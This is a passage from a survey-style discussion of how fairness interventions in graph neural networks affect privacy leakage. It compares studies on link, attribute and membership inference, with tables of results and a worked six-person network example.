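Lowering overall risk and making risk more equal were also separate effects in these results. On Spammer, flipping friend lists removed about half of the attack's margin over chance but only a quarter of the disparity. DP-SGD left the margin almost intact but reduced the disparity by a third. That reduction isn't dependable, since the disparity rose slightly, from 0.101 to 0.108, when the attack also used profiles.

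The size of a disparity also depends on how one measures it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, studied membership inference on images of handwritten digits, with each digit as a group. Under their stricter audit, which sets a separate threshold for every image, DP-SGD reduced the gap between the most and least exposed digits from 4.9 to 3.5 percentage points. Two older audits, which set thresholds from the average behaviour of many images, showed smaller gaps and no improvement from DP-SGD. Zhong and colleagues also used average scores, so the differences that remain under FairDefense could be larger than they appear.

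Differential privacy can also make predictions less equal. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that DP-SGD lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others, and examines how much this depends on the metric and the training settings. *Differentially Private Data Release on Graphs* (2024) describes a similar tension when an organisation releases a differentially private version of a network and others base decisions on it.

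### Similar predictions for similar people

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, whatever groups they belong to. Zhang, Yuan and Pan (2023), in *Unraveling Privacy Risks of Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, trained GNNs for this goal and then measured link inference. They define unfairness as

$$\text{bias}=\sum_{i<j}S_{ij}\,\|Y_i-Y_j\|^2$$

where *Y* contains a person's predicted probabilities. The similarity *S* of two people is the share of their combined neighbours that they have in common, with each person counted as their own neighbour. Adding this sum to the training loss penalises different predictions for people with similar neighbourhoods.

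In the six-person network, Ana and Ben have a similarity of 1, Ana and Cleo 0.75, and Cleo and Dan 0.33. Ana and Dan are strangers but have a similarity of 0.17 because Cleo is a friend of both, while Ana and Eva, also strangers, have zero. Every pair of friends is more similar than any pair of strangers. Training for individual fairness therefore pulls friends' predictions together, and link inference works by finding people whose predictions are close.

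The training also pulls friends of friends together, which should make the attacker's task harder. Zhang and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because few strangers have a friend in common. They underestimate the share who do by a factor of about the number of people in the network, but their argument still holds in large, sparse networks. If 10,000 people have five friends each, at most about 0.2% of a person's strangers are friends of friends. In the earlier network of 200 people with about ten friends each, the share is 38%, so the conflict between fairness and privacy should be weaker there.

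The next table shows how results on three citation graphs changed when Zhang and colleagues added the fairness term. Leakage is the attack's AUC, and all changes are relative.

| Graph | Label homophily | Bias, convolutional | Leakage, convolutional | Leakage, attention | Leakage, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | −36% | +1.8% | +2.0% | −1.5% |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | −32% | +1.9% | +2.4% | −0.3% |
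| PubMed | 0.80 | −85% | +3.5% | +1.5% | +3.4% |

Leakage rose in seven of the nine cases, though never by more than 3.5%, so fairness and privacy conflict modestly in these models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two graphs with weaker homophily and concluded that the conflict there could be limited or absent. Only the similarity graph, Credit Defaulter (homophily 0.62), supports this. Its leakage fell by 15.6% and its bias by 12.6%, so there was no conflict. On Enzymes (0.66), leakage rose by 2.2%, about as much as on the citation graphs. Enzymes looks better only on a combined score that divides the changes in bias and leakage by the loss of accuracy, and accuracy fell about four times as much there as on Cora.

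Adding differentially private noise to the edges reduced leakage by 18% on Cora with a graph convolutional network, but accuracy fell by more than 40%. Zhang and colleagues propose a gentler method. They train the model normally, then briefly continue training while giving more weight to training nodes that reduce bias and adding edges between nodes with different predicted labels. The new edges bring the outputs of previously unconnected nodes closer together. On Cora, this improved both fairness and privacy, reducing bias by 12% and leakage by 0.7%, but bias fell by only a third as much as with the fairness term alone.

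### Hiding the group from predictions and data

Individual fairness brings friends' predictions closer together, while statistical parity brings groups' predictions closer together. An attacker who wants to know someone's religion relies on differences between groups, so parity works against that attacker. If the attacker sees only yes-or-no decisions, the highest possible balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1+\text{parity gap}}{2}$$

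If a bank's parity gap is 0.30, an attacker who guesses applicants' group from its decisions can reach at most 65% balanced accuracy, and if the gap is zero, the decisions reveal nothing about group. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) make this argument for ordinary tables of records in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* and support it with tests on four datasets. They note that earlier studies found that group fairness conflicts with differential privacy and makes membership inference easier. Those studies concern different kinds of privacy, so their findings don't contradict the result here.

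The limit no longer applies if the attacker sees probabilities, since groups with equal averages can still be separable, as the FairProp example showed.

Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, applied the idea to graphs. (They later built the Taipan attack.) Their method cleans a dataset before anyone trains a GNN on it:

1. Remove the sensitive attributes and the features most strongly associated with them.
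2. Reweight the remaining features, with a penalty for any dependence on the sensitive attributes and an adversary that tries to infer them.
3. Train a GNN with adjustable edge weights, again with a penalty for predictions that depend on the sensitive attributes.
4. Delete the edges whose weights end up below a threshold.

The penalties use distance covariance, which, unlike ordinary covariance, is zero only if two variables are independent. It also works for several sensitive attributes at once.

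With a graph convolutional network, the parity gap fell from 31.4 to 4.5 points on German Credit, from 9.3 to 2.8 on Recidivism and from 9.0 to 1.4 on Credit Defaulter. Accuracy fell by about a point on German Credit and rose slightly on the other two. All three graphs connect people by similarity, so these results provide little evidence about friendship networks.

Song and Palanisamy's attacker downloads the cleaned dataset rather than querying a model, knows the sensitive attributes of up to 20% of the people, and trains a GNN to infer the rest. In a synthetic network of 2,500 people, removing bias from features and edges reduced the attack's accuracy by about 10%. Leakage also fell on German Credit, the only real dataset on which they tested it.

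Most of the improvement came from cleaning the features. On German Credit, the method deleted only a few edges, and deleting them made little difference to the attack. In the synthetic network, biased features also leaked more than biased edges, but the design made this likely because the average features of the two main groups were about 30 standard deviations apart. That gap is enough to identify everyone's group without any edges. MAPPING is therefore better evidence for cleaning features than for reducing segregation as a way to improve both fairness and attribute privacy. Like FairDefense, it has no formal guarantee.

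### Fairness for one attribute and privacy for another

People may want fair treatment with respect to one attribute and secrecy about another. Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025) tested this combination on NBA and the two Pokec samples in *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*. On NBA, they sought equal predictions across nationalities and tried to infer age group from the GNN's representations. On Pokec, they sought equal predictions across regions and tried to infer gender. They also ran membership inference attacks.

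Training with an adversary reduced unfairness but had no significant overall effect on how well the private attribute, age, could be inferred. This is expected, because an adversary that predicts nationality does not push the model to remove information about age unless the two are related. The results may differ from MAPPING's largely because MAPPING reduces unfairness and privacy leakage for the same attribute.

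Two other remedies reduced leakage but also lowered accuracy significantly. Across the study, more accurate models leaked more, so a method can look private because it has made the model less accurate, as with FairDefense on Spammer. The best results on NBA came from giving more weight to neighbours from under-represented groups and adding one of two adversarial methods. With GraphSAGE, one such combination had the highest accuracy, the smallest fairness gaps and among the lowest leakage. This is the study's most direct evidence that accuracy, fairness and privacy can improve together, but the dataset covers only about 400 players. On Pokec, all the combined methods had fairness gaps near zero.

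Surma and colleagues conclude that improving fairness often reduced accuracy or privacy. However, they found that adversarial training left privacy about the same.

### How far the aims and attacks explain the disagreement

| Study | Fairness aim | Attack | Effect on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | equal exposure of friendships | link inference | less leakage and less disparity, but less accurate models |
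| Zhang and colleagues | similar predictions for people with similar neighbourhoods | link inference | usually slightly more leakage |
| Song and Palanisamy | equal predictions across groups | inferring the same attribute from published data | less leakage |
| Surma and colleagues | equal predictions across groups | inferring another attribute; membership inference | little change from adversarial training |

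No two rows combine the same aim with the same attack, so the studies' findings can all be correct. Song and Palanisamy's results don't apply to link inference, because their attacker already has the published edges.

None of the four studies tested link inference on a model trained for equal predictions across groups. The six-person network suggests that such a test could produce the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result. After one round of averaging, a single cut-off identifies every friendship. After FairProp's correction, the strangers Ana and Dan differ by 0.25 years while the friends Ana and Cleo differ by 1.25, so no single cut-off can separate friends from strangers.

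The correction hides friendships here because every pair of strangers has different religions, so the attacker could identify friends partly by telling Catholics from Protestants. The correction moves everyone in a group by the same amount, so it wouldn't hide who is friends with whom among Catholics. In a real network, the privacy benefit would depend on how segregated the network is.

Zhang and colleagues used one aim and one attack throughout, yet leakage rose on Cora with two types of GNN and fell with a third, so aims and attacks don't explain all the variation in results. A better attack may also overturn a reassuring result. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that fairness training made ordinary classifiers more resistant to existing membership and attribute inference attacks, but they then identified a mechanism that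 makes the fairer models vulnerable.
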